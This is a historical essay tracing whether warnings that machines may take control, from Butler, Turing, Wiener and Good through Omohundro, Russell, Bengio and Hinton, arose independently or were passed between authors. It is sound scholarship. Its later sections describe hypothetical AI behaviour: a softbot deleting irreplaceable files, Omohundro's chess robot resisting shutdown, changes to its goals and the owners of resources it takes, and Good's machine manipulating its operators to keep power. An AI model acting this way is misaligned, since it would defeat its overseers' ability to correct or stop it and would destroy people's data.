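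The similarity lay in how the songs combined common materials. Both repeat one short phrase four times and then a second one, which appears four times in the earlier song and three times in the later. Neither phrase was new, but even Harrison's expert had never come across this sequence elsewhere. Both songs also had the same small ornamental note in the second repetition of the second phrase. Owen concluded that Harrison had infringed even though he had not copied deliberately, because he had subconsciously remembered a combination that had worked before.

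The ornamental note came from a recording by the keyboard player Billy Preston, who may have added it himself. Harrison left it out when he later recorded the song, so one of the most telling details would be missing if his were the only surviving version.

Other cases show how access and similarity can make up for each other. Cronin explains that in 1959 a court had no clear proof of access but inferred it because the songs were virtually identical. In a 1991 case involving Julio Iglesias, the court found too little evidence of access and, according to Cronin, only similarities in common compositional devices. In *Repp v. Webber*, a judge dismissed a claim against Andrew Lloyd Webber because the songwriter Ray Repp could not prove access, the songs were not strikingly similar, and nothing contradicted Lloyd Webber's evidence that he had composed his song himself. An appeal court disagreed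 about how much the resemblance proved and thought the evidence deserved a trial, where a jury found for Lloyd Webber.

Courts have to reach a verdict, and in a civil case they need only decide which side is more likely to be right, but a historian can leave the question open. Owen's account of Harrison's subconscious is plausible, but the evidence for it is the same access and similarity, so it is not a third reason to believe that Harrison copied.

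### How much proof to ask for

Skinner's standard is far stricter than a court's. He thought a historian who claims that one author influenced another should show that the later author knew the earlier one's work, could not have found the idea elsewhere and could not have reached it alone. Historians can often meet the first condition but hardly ever the last. Skinner also pointed out that a reader may be influenced by a chance remark, or even a misunderstanding of one, rather than by an author's main doctrines. He concluded that claims of influence can be no better than "a bet or guess".

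Hyrkkänen, in *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, agrees that intellectual influence is practically impossible to prove. Browning (2010), in *Agency and Influence in the History of Political Thought*, names R. G. Collingwood and Mark Bevir among those who have defended the concept of influence. Skinner later described his early attacks on other historians as philosophically ill-judged.

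Skinner's argument does not support the convergence argument. A lack of proof that Turing influenced a later author does not show that the later author was independent, because the same gaps in the record that prevent a historian from proving influence also prevent a historian from ruling it out. Independence is a premise of the convergence argument, so its defenders need positive evidence of independence.

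The convergence argument deals in probabilities, so it does not require certainty about independence. If the author who published second owned the first author's book, used the same unusual example and left no earlier notes, borrowing is much more likely than independent discovery. If the second author described the idea in a dated letter ten years before the first mentioned it to anyone, the chance that the second borrowed it from the first is close to zero.

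### A procedure for any two authors

The tests work best in an order that begins with dates, because dates can rule out some routes completely.

1. State the shared claim as narrowly as both texts allow, and find the earliest dated record of each person making it.
2. List the ways in which either person could have got it, including the other's publications, talks and letters, people they both knew, and older works. Cross out the routes that the dates exclude.
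3. Look for evidence that someone used the remaining routes, such as citations, contact, shared venues or funding. Treat contact and shared venues as opportunity only.
4. Compare the texts for details that the subject does not require, especially shared mistakes.
5. Find out how each person checked the claim, and whether both relied on the same data or argument.
6. Grade the origin and the checking separately. If an easy route remains open and no private record closes it, grade the origin as unknown.

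The Bernoulli numbers make a good trial. They appear in formulas for adding up powers of whole numbers. The sum of the first n fourth powers, for example, is:

1⁴ + 2⁴ + … + n⁴ = n⁵/5 + n⁴/2 + n³/3 − n/30

The number in front of the last n, here −1/30, is the fourth Bernoulli number. The corresponding number for squares is 1/6. Takakazu Seki's account of these numbers appeared in Japan in 1712, and Jacob Bernoulli's appeared in Switzerland in 1713. The two books agree on these precise values.

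Both books were published posthumously. Bernoulli died in 1705 and Seki in 1708, so neither can have read the other's book. Ideas could still have passed between them through letters or travellers, or both could have drawn on older works. Whitty notes that the numbers were already implicit in a formula of 1631 by the German mathematician Johann Faulhaber, and that sums of powers had a long history in Greece, India and the Muslim world. Japan had little contact with Europe at the time, but Dutch merchants traded at Nagasaki. Silke Wimmer-Zagier and the mathematician Don Zagier examined the possible interactions between the two mathematical cultures and, Whitty reports, judged the discoveries to be independent.

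Anyone who solves the problem correctly gets the same numbers, so their appearance in both books is not evidence of copying. A miscalculation in both books would be more suspicious. Wimmer-Zagier and Zagier argue that the discovery is striking because it is so specific and did not follow inevitably from a general trend in the science. This makes it unlikely that the two men picked it up from the mathematical trends of their day. But they were both working on the same old problem, and looking for a general solution to it leads to these numbers.

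Each man could also check his formulas without relying on the other. For n = 3, the fourth powers add up to 1 + 16 + 81 = 98, and the formula gives 48.6 + 40.5 + 9 − 0.1 = 98. The origin therefore deserves a grade between a shared technical problem and full isolation, with a small doubt about older works, and the checking deserves the highest grade. Most pairs of authors are harder to judge because they lived long enough to read each other's work.

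## Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good under the tests

Butler died in 1902, when Wiener was seven and ten years before Turing was born, so any influence between Butler and Turing, Wiener or Good could only have come from Butler. The other three were contemporaries and could learn of each other's ideas from print, radio or conversation. The record of who met whom and who had read what is fairly good, and most of it counts against independence.

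### Butler as a common source

In the last sentence of his lecture *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing predicts that machines will at some stage take over, and refers listeners to Butler's *Erewhon* for how this might happen (text in *The Essential Turing*, edited by Copeland, 2004). He had already listed the novel in the bibliography of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, specifying the three chapters that contain "The Book of the Machines".

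Wiener also brought up Butler in the second paragraph of his 1960 article in *Science*, which he adapted from an address he gave in Chicago on 27 December 1959. He complained that people had contradicted Butler's predictions because they assumed that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. Later in the article, he wrote that "the catastrophe foreseen by Butler" was coming nearer as machines improved.

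He had used Butler's name in much the same way eleven years earlier, in the introduction to *Cybernetics*, his book on control and communication in animals and machines. In a passage in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he wrote that automation had turned the dominance of machines, "as imagined by Samuel Butler", into an immediate problem. The book came out on 22 October 1948, according to Williams's (2024) thesis on British cybernetics, *A serendipity of mavericks*.

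Both men therefore knew Butler's idea before they gave their best-known warnings, and both attached his name to the claim that machines might take over. This does not quite prove they got the idea from him, because Butler was the obvious name to mention. Gonçalves (2023) gives two examples in *Irony with a Point*, a study of Turing's remarks about the future. George Orwell discussed *Erewhon* in a BBC broadcast for schools in 1945. In June 1949, days after The Times quoted Turing as saying that machines might eventually compete with the human intellect on equal terms, a Benedictine monk wrote to the paper about guarding against hostile machines "like Butler's Erewhonians". Someone who had the idea unaided, or took it from a play about robots, could easily have added Butler's name afterwards.

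There is some evidence that Turing read Butler before he thought about building an intelligent machine. His mother, Sara Turing, wrote in her 1959 biography that he was particularly fond of *Erewhon* in his late teens, around 1930, and that it "possibly set him to think about" building one. Her memory is not ideal evidence, because she wrote after his death and printed the 1951 lecture in the same book, and the lecture's last line may have shaped what she remembered.

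A 1948 report by Turing is better evidence. In it he compares the prospect of machine rivals to "our being superseded by some other animal species", which Gonçalves recognises as Butler's central idea, although Turing did not name Butler there. Proudfoot (2015), in *Mocking AI Panic*, points out that Butler and Turing both used "superseded", but the word is too common to prove much. Turing also met P. N. Furbank in 1948. Furbank's book on Butler had just come out in a Cambridge edition, and he later became Turing's literary executor.

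Turing's bibliography also gives the wrong date for *Erewhon*, 1865 instead of 1872. If another early writer on thinking machines gives the same date, that writer probably took the reference from Turing's paper.

Butler is thus a close common source for Turing and Wiener, at least for the bare idea that machines might come to rule people. Wiener examined the borrowed idea more than Turing did. He argued that the machines of Butler's day "involved only power", whereas newer ones also did some thinking and communicating, and he cited checkers programs that could beat their programmers. Turing's lecture is mostly about whether a machine could think and how a schoolmaster might educate it. He mentions the takeover only in the last paragraph and gives two brief reasons for it.

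Scholars also disagree about whether Turing was worried at all. Proudfoot thinks he was poking fun at people who feared machines, as Butler had. Copeland calls the closing vision "comic-strip stuff", though he credits Turing with grasping how much computers might do. Gonçalves reads it as serious satire aimed at intellectuals who expected to stay on top, and finds the same argument in Turing's work every year from 1947 to 1951. That repetition makes it unlikely that Turing was only joking. But on this reading, he rather looked forward to machines that would humble the powerful. He may have believed that machines would take control without thinking this would be bad for most people, in which case his views support only part of the AI control concern.

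### Meetings and go-betweens

Turing and Wiener met in 1947 at Teddington, England, where Turing was designing a computer for the National Physical Laboratory. In the introduction to *Cybernetics*, Wiener recalled that they discussed the fundamental ideas of cybernetics. He did not mention any talk of Butler or of machines escaping control, so the meeting shows only that they had the opportunity to discuss them.

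The meeting does not explain Turing's interest in machines that learn, because he had already lectured on the subject that February. He said in the lecture that he wanted a machine that could learn from experience, and that letting it alter its own instructions would make this possible. Both men later used the idea of learning machines to answer people who said that a computer can do only what its programmer tells it.

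Good knew Turing much better. *The Ratio Club*, by Husbands and Holland, describes Good as the main statistician under Turing and the mathematician Max Newman at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. Good later said of Turing's part in the war that "we might have lost it without him". Colleagues remembered Turing talking at Bletchley about machines that could learn and play chess, and in 1948 he and Good were still exchanging letters about chess-playing machines.

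Turing and Good also belonged to the Ratio Club, a dining club whose members argued about brains and machines in the basement of a London hospital. It met regularly from September 1949 to 1955 and held a reunion in 1958. Turing joined after the first meeting, according to the Archives Hub description of the founder's papers. Good had reached Bletchley in 1941 and Turing died in 1954, so Good had thirteen years in which he could have heard Turing's views in person.

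The club's founder, the neurologist John Bates, wanted people "who had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared", and *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises* describes British cybernetics as having started separately from the American version. This suggests independence from Wiener, but the ideas Bates meant were about feedback and information in brains and machines. A scientist could have had all of them without ever worrying that machines might take over.

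Bates also relaxed his rule for John Westcott, an engineer who had just spent a year in Wiener's laboratory. Wiener intended to visit at least once, but travel difficulties and poor health seem to have prevented him. His colleague Warren McCulloch did attend. A photograph in *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians* (2012) shows Wiener and McCulloch at a 1951 congress in Paris with two members of the club, W. Ross Ashby and Grey Walter. Proudfoot reports that in 1948 Walter had already called the new machines "mechanical monsters" and found "something sinister" in them. Wiener's worries could therefore have reached Turing or Good through any of four people. Whether they did is unknown, but Bates kept many of the club's records, which historians could search for evidence.

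### Who could have known Turing's lecture

Turing's 1951 lecture first appeared in print in 1959, when Sara Turing included it, with some errors, in her biography of him. Copeland published a corrected text in 1999. The Turing Archive at King's College, Cambridge, has reviews and cuttings about the biography that begin on 28 November 1959. Wiener spoke in Chicago 29 days later. He could just about have read the book in time, but he did not need it, because he had been writing about Butler and the dominance of machines since 1948.

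Before 1959, people could know the lecture only if they had heard it, seen a typescript or talked to someone who had. Turing gave it on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme that the BBC produced in Manchester. The regular panel included Newman, the philosopher Michael Polanyi and the mathematician Peter Hilton, another veteran of Bletchley. Newman, who had been Good's wartime chief, may therefore have discussed the lecture with Turing on air. The catalogue of Turing's papers lists two versions of the text. One has pages numbered 96 to 101, so it may once have been part of a longer document. A record of who received copies would help settle who knew the lecture early.

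Turing's other broadcast, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, went out on 15 May 1951 and again on 3 July, so anyone in Britain with a radio could have heard it.

Good gave his IBM lecture on the intelligence explosion in June 1959, more than five months before the first of those reviews, so he cannot have taken anything in it from the printed biography. This is only weak evidence that he was independent of Turing. He was living in Britain when Turing was on the radio, and he could have asked Turing about the subject at the club. Turing's 1950 paper, which was also in print, discusses people who hope that machines cannot think because the consequences "would be too dreadful", and its bibliography would have led Good to Butler.

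### The off switch and the three wishes

Given the dates, Turing's ideas could have reached Good in many ways, so we should also compare their wording. Both men mentioned cutting a machine's power, Turing in his May broadcast and Good in 1970. In the passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, Good attributed the suggestion to "some people" before explaining why it might fail.

Good may have been answering Turing. But many others must have made the same obvious suggestion in the nineteen years between the two remarks, so the fact that both mention a switch is poor evidence that Good borrowed from Turing.

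Good added more unusual details, none of which are in Turing's broadcasts. His machine recommends older operators, who will not worry about losing their jobs, and has its critics ridiculed as "Ludditeniks". The nearest parallel is in Wiener's article, which compares an intelligent machine to a clever Greek slave who must often have dominated his less intelligent Roman owner. In both cases the servant gains power by being useful. The resemblance is loose, though, and Good had worked for British intelligence for years, so he could have imagined an adviser who manages his superiors without Wiener's example.

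Wiener's distinctive details are stories about magic that carries out orders literally. In one, a sorcerer's apprentice makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns because he does not know the spell to stop it, a version of the off-switch problem. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man with three wishes asks for £200 and receives it as compensation after his son dies at work.

Neither Turing's broadcasts nor Good's warnings of 1959 and 1970 contain anything like these stories. Good wrote in 1959 that machines should have the aim of serving human beings, and such a story would have shown at once how that aim could go wrong. Its absence is some evidence that he was not drawing on Wiener's argument, but not strong evidence, because people often remember an idea and forget the example that came with it.

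### Lem in Kraków

The Polish novelist and essayist Stanisław Lem (1921–2006) looks like a better candidate for independence. He wrote in Polish, under a communist government, and in the early 1950s official doctrine in the Soviet bloc condemned cybernetics. In *Summa Technologiae* (1964) he discussed the possibility of machines that are more intelligent than people and the dangers of letting one govern.

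Lem, however, said he read *Cybernetics* in the late 1940s. He was then an assistant at Mieczysław Choynowski's seminar on the study of science in Kraków, which received books from institutions in the United States and Canada. If he remembered correctly, he had Wiener's book within about two years of its publication. Its introduction also mentions Butler's idea, so Lem could have encountered both men's worries in the same book.

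People do misremember such dates. In a 1960 article, Wiener wrote that *Cybernetics* had come out "some 13 years ago", when it had been between eleven and twelve. But a mistake of a few years would hardly matter here, because Lem published *Dialogi*, a book largely about cybernetics, in 1957. In *Summa Technologiae* he also discusses Ashby's proposal for a machine that would amplify intelligence, so he knew of the work of at least one Ratio Club member.

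Lem wrote about a dangerous, partly mechanical being in his 1946 serial *The Man from Mars*, before *Cybernetics* was published. But that being comes from another planet, so the story has little bearing on whether people can control machines they build.

### Ten pairs

The five authors make ten pairs, and the table grades each pair only on the general fear that machines may take control. "Unknown" means that the later author could easily have encountered the earlier author's idea, and no private record rules this out.

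| Pair | Main connection | Verdict | Confidence | Find that could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler and Turing | Turing cites *Erewhon* in 1950 and 1951 | Direct transmission | High | A note by Turing about machine takeover from before he read the novel |
| Butler and Wiener | Wiener cites Butler in 1948 and 1959 | Direct transmission | Fairly high | A letter showing that Wiener had the worry first and learned of Butler later |
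| Butler and Good | Turing as a go-between | Unknown, transmission likely | Moderate | A notebook of Good's with the worry in it from before 1941 |
| Butler and Lem | *Cybernetics* as a go-between | Transmission | Moderate | A Lem manuscript on the subject from before he read Wiener |
| Turing and Wiener | Butler, and their talk in 1947 | Close common source | High | Notes of the 1947 talk, which might show direct transmission as well |
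| Turing and Good | Bletchley, letters and the Ratio Club | Unknown, transmission likely | Moderate | Club notes of Turing discussing takeover, or an early notebook of Good's |
| Turing and Lem | Butler, through Wiener | Common source at one remove | Low | Evidence that Lem read Turing in the 1950s |
| Wiener and Good | Wiener's books and shared acquaintances | Unknown | Low | Good's copy of *Cybernetics* with dated notes |
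| Wiener and Lem | Lem read *Cybernetics* | Direct transmission | Fairly high | Seminar records showing that the book arrived much later than Lem recalled |
| Good and Lem | Wiener and Ashby | Common source likely | Low | Letters or drafts showing that either man had the worry before he knew their work |

On this evidence, the general fear goes back mainly to Butler. Taylor and Dorin recount that he published his letter in The Press on 13 June 1863, under the name Cellarius, a few years after reading Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. He took the idea of evolution from Darwin but seems to have extended it to machines himself. That makes him the most original of the five on this point, though also the least likely to have meant it seriously.

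Thousands of people read *Erewhon* and took it only as satire, but Turing and Wiener, who understood computers as well as anyone alive, both concluded by 1948 that the new machines made Butler's idea a real possibility. If they reached that judgement separately, it would still be a genuine convergence between two experts, even though neither of them originated the idea.

They may have reached this judgement partly on their own, but they had talked in 1947, and others were making the same connection. Proudfoot quotes mid-1940s newspapers warning that "the controlled monster" could rapidly become "the monster in control".

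### Ideas that did not come from Butler

Good's intelligence explosion has a better claim to originality, since neither Butler nor Wiener argued for anything like it. Burden and colleagues trace the idea to his 1965 paper, but his 1959 lecture already describes a machine that people put to work "designing an even better machine".

Some of the ideas were available earlier. Turing spoke in 1947 about a machine that alters its own instructions. In 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann lectured at a meeting in California on automata that can build others more complex than themselves. McCulloch took part in that meeting and later visited the Ratio Club, so Good could have heard about the lecture before it was published in 1951.

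Readers commenting on Muehlhauser's timeline suggest even earlier dates. One says that Good hinted at the intelligence explosion in 1951. Another suggests that von Neumann may have been the first to talk explicitly about machines that create more intelligent machines. The von Neumann passages in the timeline do not explicitly describe such machines.

Good probably reached the decisive idea, runaway growth in intelligence, on his own. A paper or letter in which Turing or von Neumann made the same argument to him would overturn this conclusion. Even if Good did reach the idea independently, that gives the convergence argument little support, because Vinge took it from Good and none of the other four authors considered here is known to have reached it separately. For now it looks like a singleton. It would become a multiple if von Neumann turned out to have had the same idea without Good's knowledge.

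Wiener also made his point about badly stated purposes before his famous article, in an essay he drafted in 1949 for The New York Times, which never published it. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* describes the draft, now in the archives of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The draft already contains the monkey's paw, the genie in the bottle and the war machine that wins only on points. Wiener warned that machines would do what people actually ask, "not what we ought to ask them to do".

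The draft rules out Good's 1959 lecture and Turing's 1951 broadcasts as Wiener's sources for the idea, but it does not show that he was independent of everyone. He took the moral from well-known tales, and others who knew such tales could have drawn the same lesson about machines.

Jack Williamson apparently did so before him in *With Folded Hands*, a 1947 story about robots whose orders to protect people make life unbearable. The danger is much the same as in Wiener's draft, so Wiener and Williamson may be a better candidate for a multiple than any of the ten pairs in the table. But they shared a culture full of stories about wishes that go wrong, and Wiener may have read Williamson. He liked science fiction enough to publish a story of his own in 1952. A letter in which Wiener made the argument before Williamson's story appeared in the summer of 1947 would show that he did not get it there.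 A copy of the magazine among his papers would make borrowing more likely.

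## Warnings by computer scientists since 1994 under the tests

By the 1990s, anyone in AI research could have come across the idea of dangerous machines in a novel, a film or Vinge's 1993 essay, so the computer scientists who have given warnings since then cannot have been fully isolated from it. The record is more helpful on narrower points, such as when someone first encountered a particular argument, why they accepted it, and whether grants and meetings came before or after.

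### Weld and Etzioni's softbot

In the early 1990s Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, were studying "softbots", programs that carry out a user's orders on a computer. Their paper *The First Law of Robotics* (1994) describes a softbot whose user tells it to bring disk use below 90 per cent. It succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files without backing them up. In the paper's other example, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway.

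They proposed constraints that would outrank orders. The constraint dont-disturb(C) forbids an agent to make the condition C false wherever it was true at the start. If W₀ is the world at the start and Wⱼ is the world after the agent's jth action, the rule for every j and every instance of C is:

if C holds in W₀, then C holds in Wⱼ

Suppose C is the condition that every file either still exists or is on a backup tape. Before the softbot adds a deletion to its plan, it checks whether the deletion would violate C. If the file is not on tape, the softbot must either copy it there first or drop the deletion and look for another way to free up space. A weaker constraint, restore(C), requires only that the softbot make C true again by the time it finishes, and a direct order overrides it.

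This is the third component claim, that a machine may fulfil its goal in unwanted ways. Only Wiener argued for it among the five early authors, so it is valuable to find others who reached it. Weld and Etzioni also supported the sixth claim, since they wanted credible safeguards before anyone released autonomous agents. But they assumed an agent that knows everything relevant about its surroundings and obeys its constraints. They did not suggest that machines would surpass people or resist correction, so reading the whole AI control concern into their paper would be adumbrationism. Etzioni later became a well-known sceptic about superintelligence.

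Weld and Etzioni credited their idea to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose 1942 story "Runaround" set out three laws of robotics. The first forbids a robot to harm a human being. The rest of their reference list is mostly research on automated planning, with one survey of software safety. They cite none of Turing, Wiener, Good or Vinge. Missing citations alone are weak evidence of independence, but the other evidence also suggests it. Their funding came from a university fund, the Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation, and the Singularity Institute was founded six years later.

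Weld and Etzioni therefore have a strong claim to independence from the Extropians and their successors, but not from science fiction, since they took from Asimov the principle that avoiding harm comes before obedience. Their example of a softbot that wipes a disk seems to come more from their own work, because deleting the wrong files was an everyday hazard for anyone who wrote file-management programs.

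### Omohundro's chess robot

Steve Omohundro ran Self-Aware Systems, a company trying to build AI that could improve its own program. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would develop certain "drives" unless its designers explicitly counteracted them. The paper appeared in a conference volume in 2008 and became one of the most cited in the field.

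His argument begins with economics. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley could drive in circles for ever, burning fuel for no benefit. An AI that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove such weaknesses. A theorem that goes back to von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern shows that an agent without them acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a *utility function*, which gives each possible outcome a score.

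Omohundro then imagined a robot whose utility function is the number of chess games it wins. If someone switches it off, it wins no more games, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has reasons to stop people from altering its utility function and to acquire more energy, matter and computing power, whoever owns them. In a March 2008 talk, he compared such a robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" (transcript in Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*).

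Omohundro gave a new reason for the fourth component claim. Good had imagined a machine that schemes to stay in power, and Omohundro explained in general terms why a machine with a harmless goal might do so.

The evidence on where Omohundro got the worry mostly counts against independence. At the Singularity Summit in September 2007, which Yudkowsky's institute organised, Omohundro (2007) quoted Good on the ultraintelligent machine and remarked that Yudkowsky had already mentioned the passage. The institute interviewed him in October, according to Self-Aware Systems (2009). At a November event of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, Omohundro (2007) quoted Good again and drew on the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler. He thanks Yudkowsky and Drexler, among others, in the paper's acknowledgements.

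The March 2008 talk took place in Memphis, at a workshop after the first conference on artificial general intelligence. Goertzel's *Announcement* (2007) had advertised the conference on SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky founded. The programme, AGI Conference's *AGI-08 Conference* (2008), lists Omohundro as chair of one session and panellist in another, so his audience included the people most likely to know Yudkowsky's arguments.

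However, Omohundro told the September audience that he had already written a paper with the full argument and a mathematical appendix, so he cannot have taken the argument from Yudkowsky's talk that day. He could have taken parts of it from Yudkowsky's earlier writing, which had been online for years.

The evidence is better on what deepened Omohundro's concern. In *Steve Omohundro on AI Risks*, a blog post from the same month as the Memphis talk, Peter (2008) wrote that he thought Omohundro's most important concerns resembled Yudkowsky's. Peter also reported that Omohundro had largely stopped trying to create intelligent software because he worried about how to specify its goals safely. Omohundro had once proposed an AI whose goals included shutting itself off after a set time. Carl Shulman, who was in the circle around the Singularity Institute, pointed out that the machine would have to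 allow for a small chance that physics differs from how it appears, and that its calculations about that unlikely case could disrupt the plan. Omohundro said this had helped to change his mind. In Memphis, he also credited Shulman with one of the exceptions to his argument, in which a machine might gain by changing its own goals to make a threat believable.

Omohundro gave up work on his own product, which is good evidence that he meant what he wrote. There is no similarly good evidence that Butler meant what he wrote. However, Omohundro's decision is not evidence that he reached the worry alone. His derivation from economics has a better claim to originality than his general concern. The derivation also counts as a real check, because it put the concern in a form that others could test for mistakes.

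### The Extropians' private messages

The largest known gap in this record is the private early messages on the Extropians' mailing list. Accounts disagree about which dates the surviving archive covers. Some messages are readable, including one that Bostrom sent in 1996. It resurfaced in January 2023, and he apologised for its racist content. A relevant message from Omohundro, or from someone he knew well, could establish a connection years before 2007.

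Finding nothing would be much weaker evidence. Suppose a historian thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a certain researcher picked up the worry from the list. Suppose also that, if this happened, a search of the surviving messages would have a 30 per cent chance of revealing it. A fruitless search then lowers the chance from 50 per cent to 0.35/0.85, or 41 per cent. Even a complete archive would leave out conversations at parties and conferences, and the researcher might have heard the idea from a subscriber without joining the list.

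The missing messages are one more reason to grade the origin of Omohundro's warning as unknown. He spoke at the same events as people who had taken part in these discussions, so it is easy to imagine the ideas reaching him by an undocumented route. The gap leaves only a small doubt about Weld and Etzioni, because nothing comparable connects them to the list and their softbot can be explained without such a connection.

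### Russell's textbook and his later book

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the leading AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. *Professor Stuart Russell's talk at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risks*, an account of a 2015 lecture, traces his interest to a question at the end of the 1994 first edition, "What if we succeed?" The question in early editions came from David Lodge's novel *Small World*, in which a young man baffles a panel of literary theorists by asking what would follow if they were right.

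Russell was therefore asking about the consequences of success in the same year that Weld and Etzioni published their paper, though this was a question rather than a warning. The book's treatment of the danger grew as Russell and Norvig read more. The second edition, in 2003, quoted Good and Vinge. The third, in 2009, named Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for AI that is safe and beneficial by design, as a concern. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* reproduces the sentence, which cites Yudkowsky and Omohundro. According to MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), the book's section on risks gave a paragraph or two to each of five other risks, including lost jobs and too much leisure, before its final subsection, on the possibility of AI ending the human race.

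Russell's story of his change of mind comes later. *AI and Uncertainty* sets it on a winter evening in 2014, when he was on sabbatical in France and taking the Paris Metro to a choir rehearsal. He was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* and thought that AI should support moments like this one. An interview by de Quetteville, in *Will AI rule the world?*, dates the same journey to "nearly 10 years ago". The imprecision matters little, because Russell's insight was about a remedy. He concluded that engineers should stop giving machines fixed objectives and build ones that remain uncertain about what people want. His textbook had cited Yudkowsky and Omohundro about five years earlier, so this cannot have been his first exposure to the danger.

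Russell did not need Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, to persuade him, though. That spring he had already put his name to an article warning about superintelligent machines, with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Tegmark was then setting up the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies. In January 2015, according to the World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015), Russell drafted and was the first to sign an open letter, published by the institute, calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial".

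Russell knew the tradition when he wrote *Human Compatible* (2019), which discusses Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good and cites Omohundro and Bostrom. His coffee-fetching robot, which resists being switched off because it can't fetch coffee if it is dead, closely resembles Omohundro's chess robot. Russell also quotes Wiener, so their agreement about badly stated purposes is not evidence of independent convergence.

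Russell also checked the argument, and part of it changed as a result. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two Berkeley colleagues considered a robot that is unsure whether a person wants it to do something. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. The robot has three options:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.
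- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting for the person to decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person will allow the action if it is good and switch the robot off if it is bad.

A robot that is unsure of an action's value does best by leaving the switch alone, while one that is certain gains nothing by waiting for a person's judgment, which is closer to Omohundro's case. The result depends on the person judging correctly, so it is far from a general solution. But it shows that a machine's resistance to being switched off depends partly on how sure it is of its goal, which Omohundro's talks of 2007 and 2008 did not bring out.

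The large grants came too late to have caused Russell's view. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) records $5,555,550 over five years to launch his research centre. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism, explained that Russell seemed more focused on the risks it cared about than any comparably senior mainstream academic that it knew of. It therefore chose him for a view he already held. He also received about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the Pentagon's research agency and $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019) lists a later grant of $200,000, and its *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) lists a renewal of $11,955,246.

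The grants matter more for people who came after Russell. Open Philanthropy hoped the centre would lead more researchers to work on AI safety. If it did, some later warnings will come from people who share a teacher, a reading list and a funder, and their agreement with Russell will provide little evidence that they reached their views independently.

The venues were also linked. Russell gave his 2015 lecture at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had helped to set up. Krakovna wrote up the lecture for the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn also co-founded, in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (2015). The publisher's sample of Russell's *Human Compatible* includes praise from Tallinn. By then Russell was at the centre of a small network, but his 1994 question shows that he had been thinking about the subject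 long before the network formed.

### Bengio and Hinton in 2023

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Bengio and Hinton both warned about AI risk in the spring of 2023, while LeCun remains unconvinced by such warnings. Bengio and Hinton's own statements show that each already knew the argument and had changed his mind mainly about how soon it would matter, though many people thought the two experts had reached the same conclusion at once.

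Bengio had encountered concerns about AI risk by 2019 at the latest, when he endorsed *Human Compatible* and summed up its central problem as machines that do what people ask but not what they really intend. He has since said that he had heard such worries for years, including from students, and had not given them enough attention. The success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, led him to take them more seriously. He told a US Senate hearing in July 2023 that he and others had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away and now believed it could arrive within a few years or decades.

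Bengio's May 2023 essay on rogue AI, which Gebru criticised for citing Bostrom, does more than repeat Bostrom and counts as a real check by the signs described earlier. Bengio set out hypotheses and drew conclusions from them one at a time, so that readers could see which step they rejected. He argued that human-level intelligence must be possible in machines because brains are a kind of machine, and that computers would then surpass people because they can share information much faster. He also proposed a way to avoid the danger that came from his own research interests, which was to build AI systems that explain and predict but do not pursue goals in the world.

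Funding is a harder test in Bengio's case. In 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $2.4 million for safety research at his institute in Montreal. This was six years before he publicly raised the alarm, so the grant could have influenced him. But the long delay fits Bengio's own account better than the idea that the grant bought his warning. The grant may have had a subtler effect by keeping people who worried about AI safety close to him.

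The timing is clearer in Hinton's case. In May 2023, as he left Google, he told The New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He told MIT Technology Review that the human brain has about 100 trillion connections and a large language model at most about a trillion, yet the model contains far more knowledge than any one person has. He therefore suspected that the model's learning algorithm might be better than the brain's. He added that many copies of a digital model can learn different things and share them at once, which people cannot do.

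Turing had made a similar point in his 1951 lecture. The similarity isn't evidence that Hinton borrowed the idea, because copying and sharing are obvious advantages of being digital. Hinton's version also rests on decades of experience with machines that learn, which Turing didn't have.

Hinton knew of the concern about control by 2015, when The New Yorker reported his conversation with Bostrom at a meeting in London. Hinton did not expect human-level AI before 2070. Asked whether people could control it, he replied that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He gave much the same reason in 2023, so he had doubted control for at least eight years, though his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive had changed.

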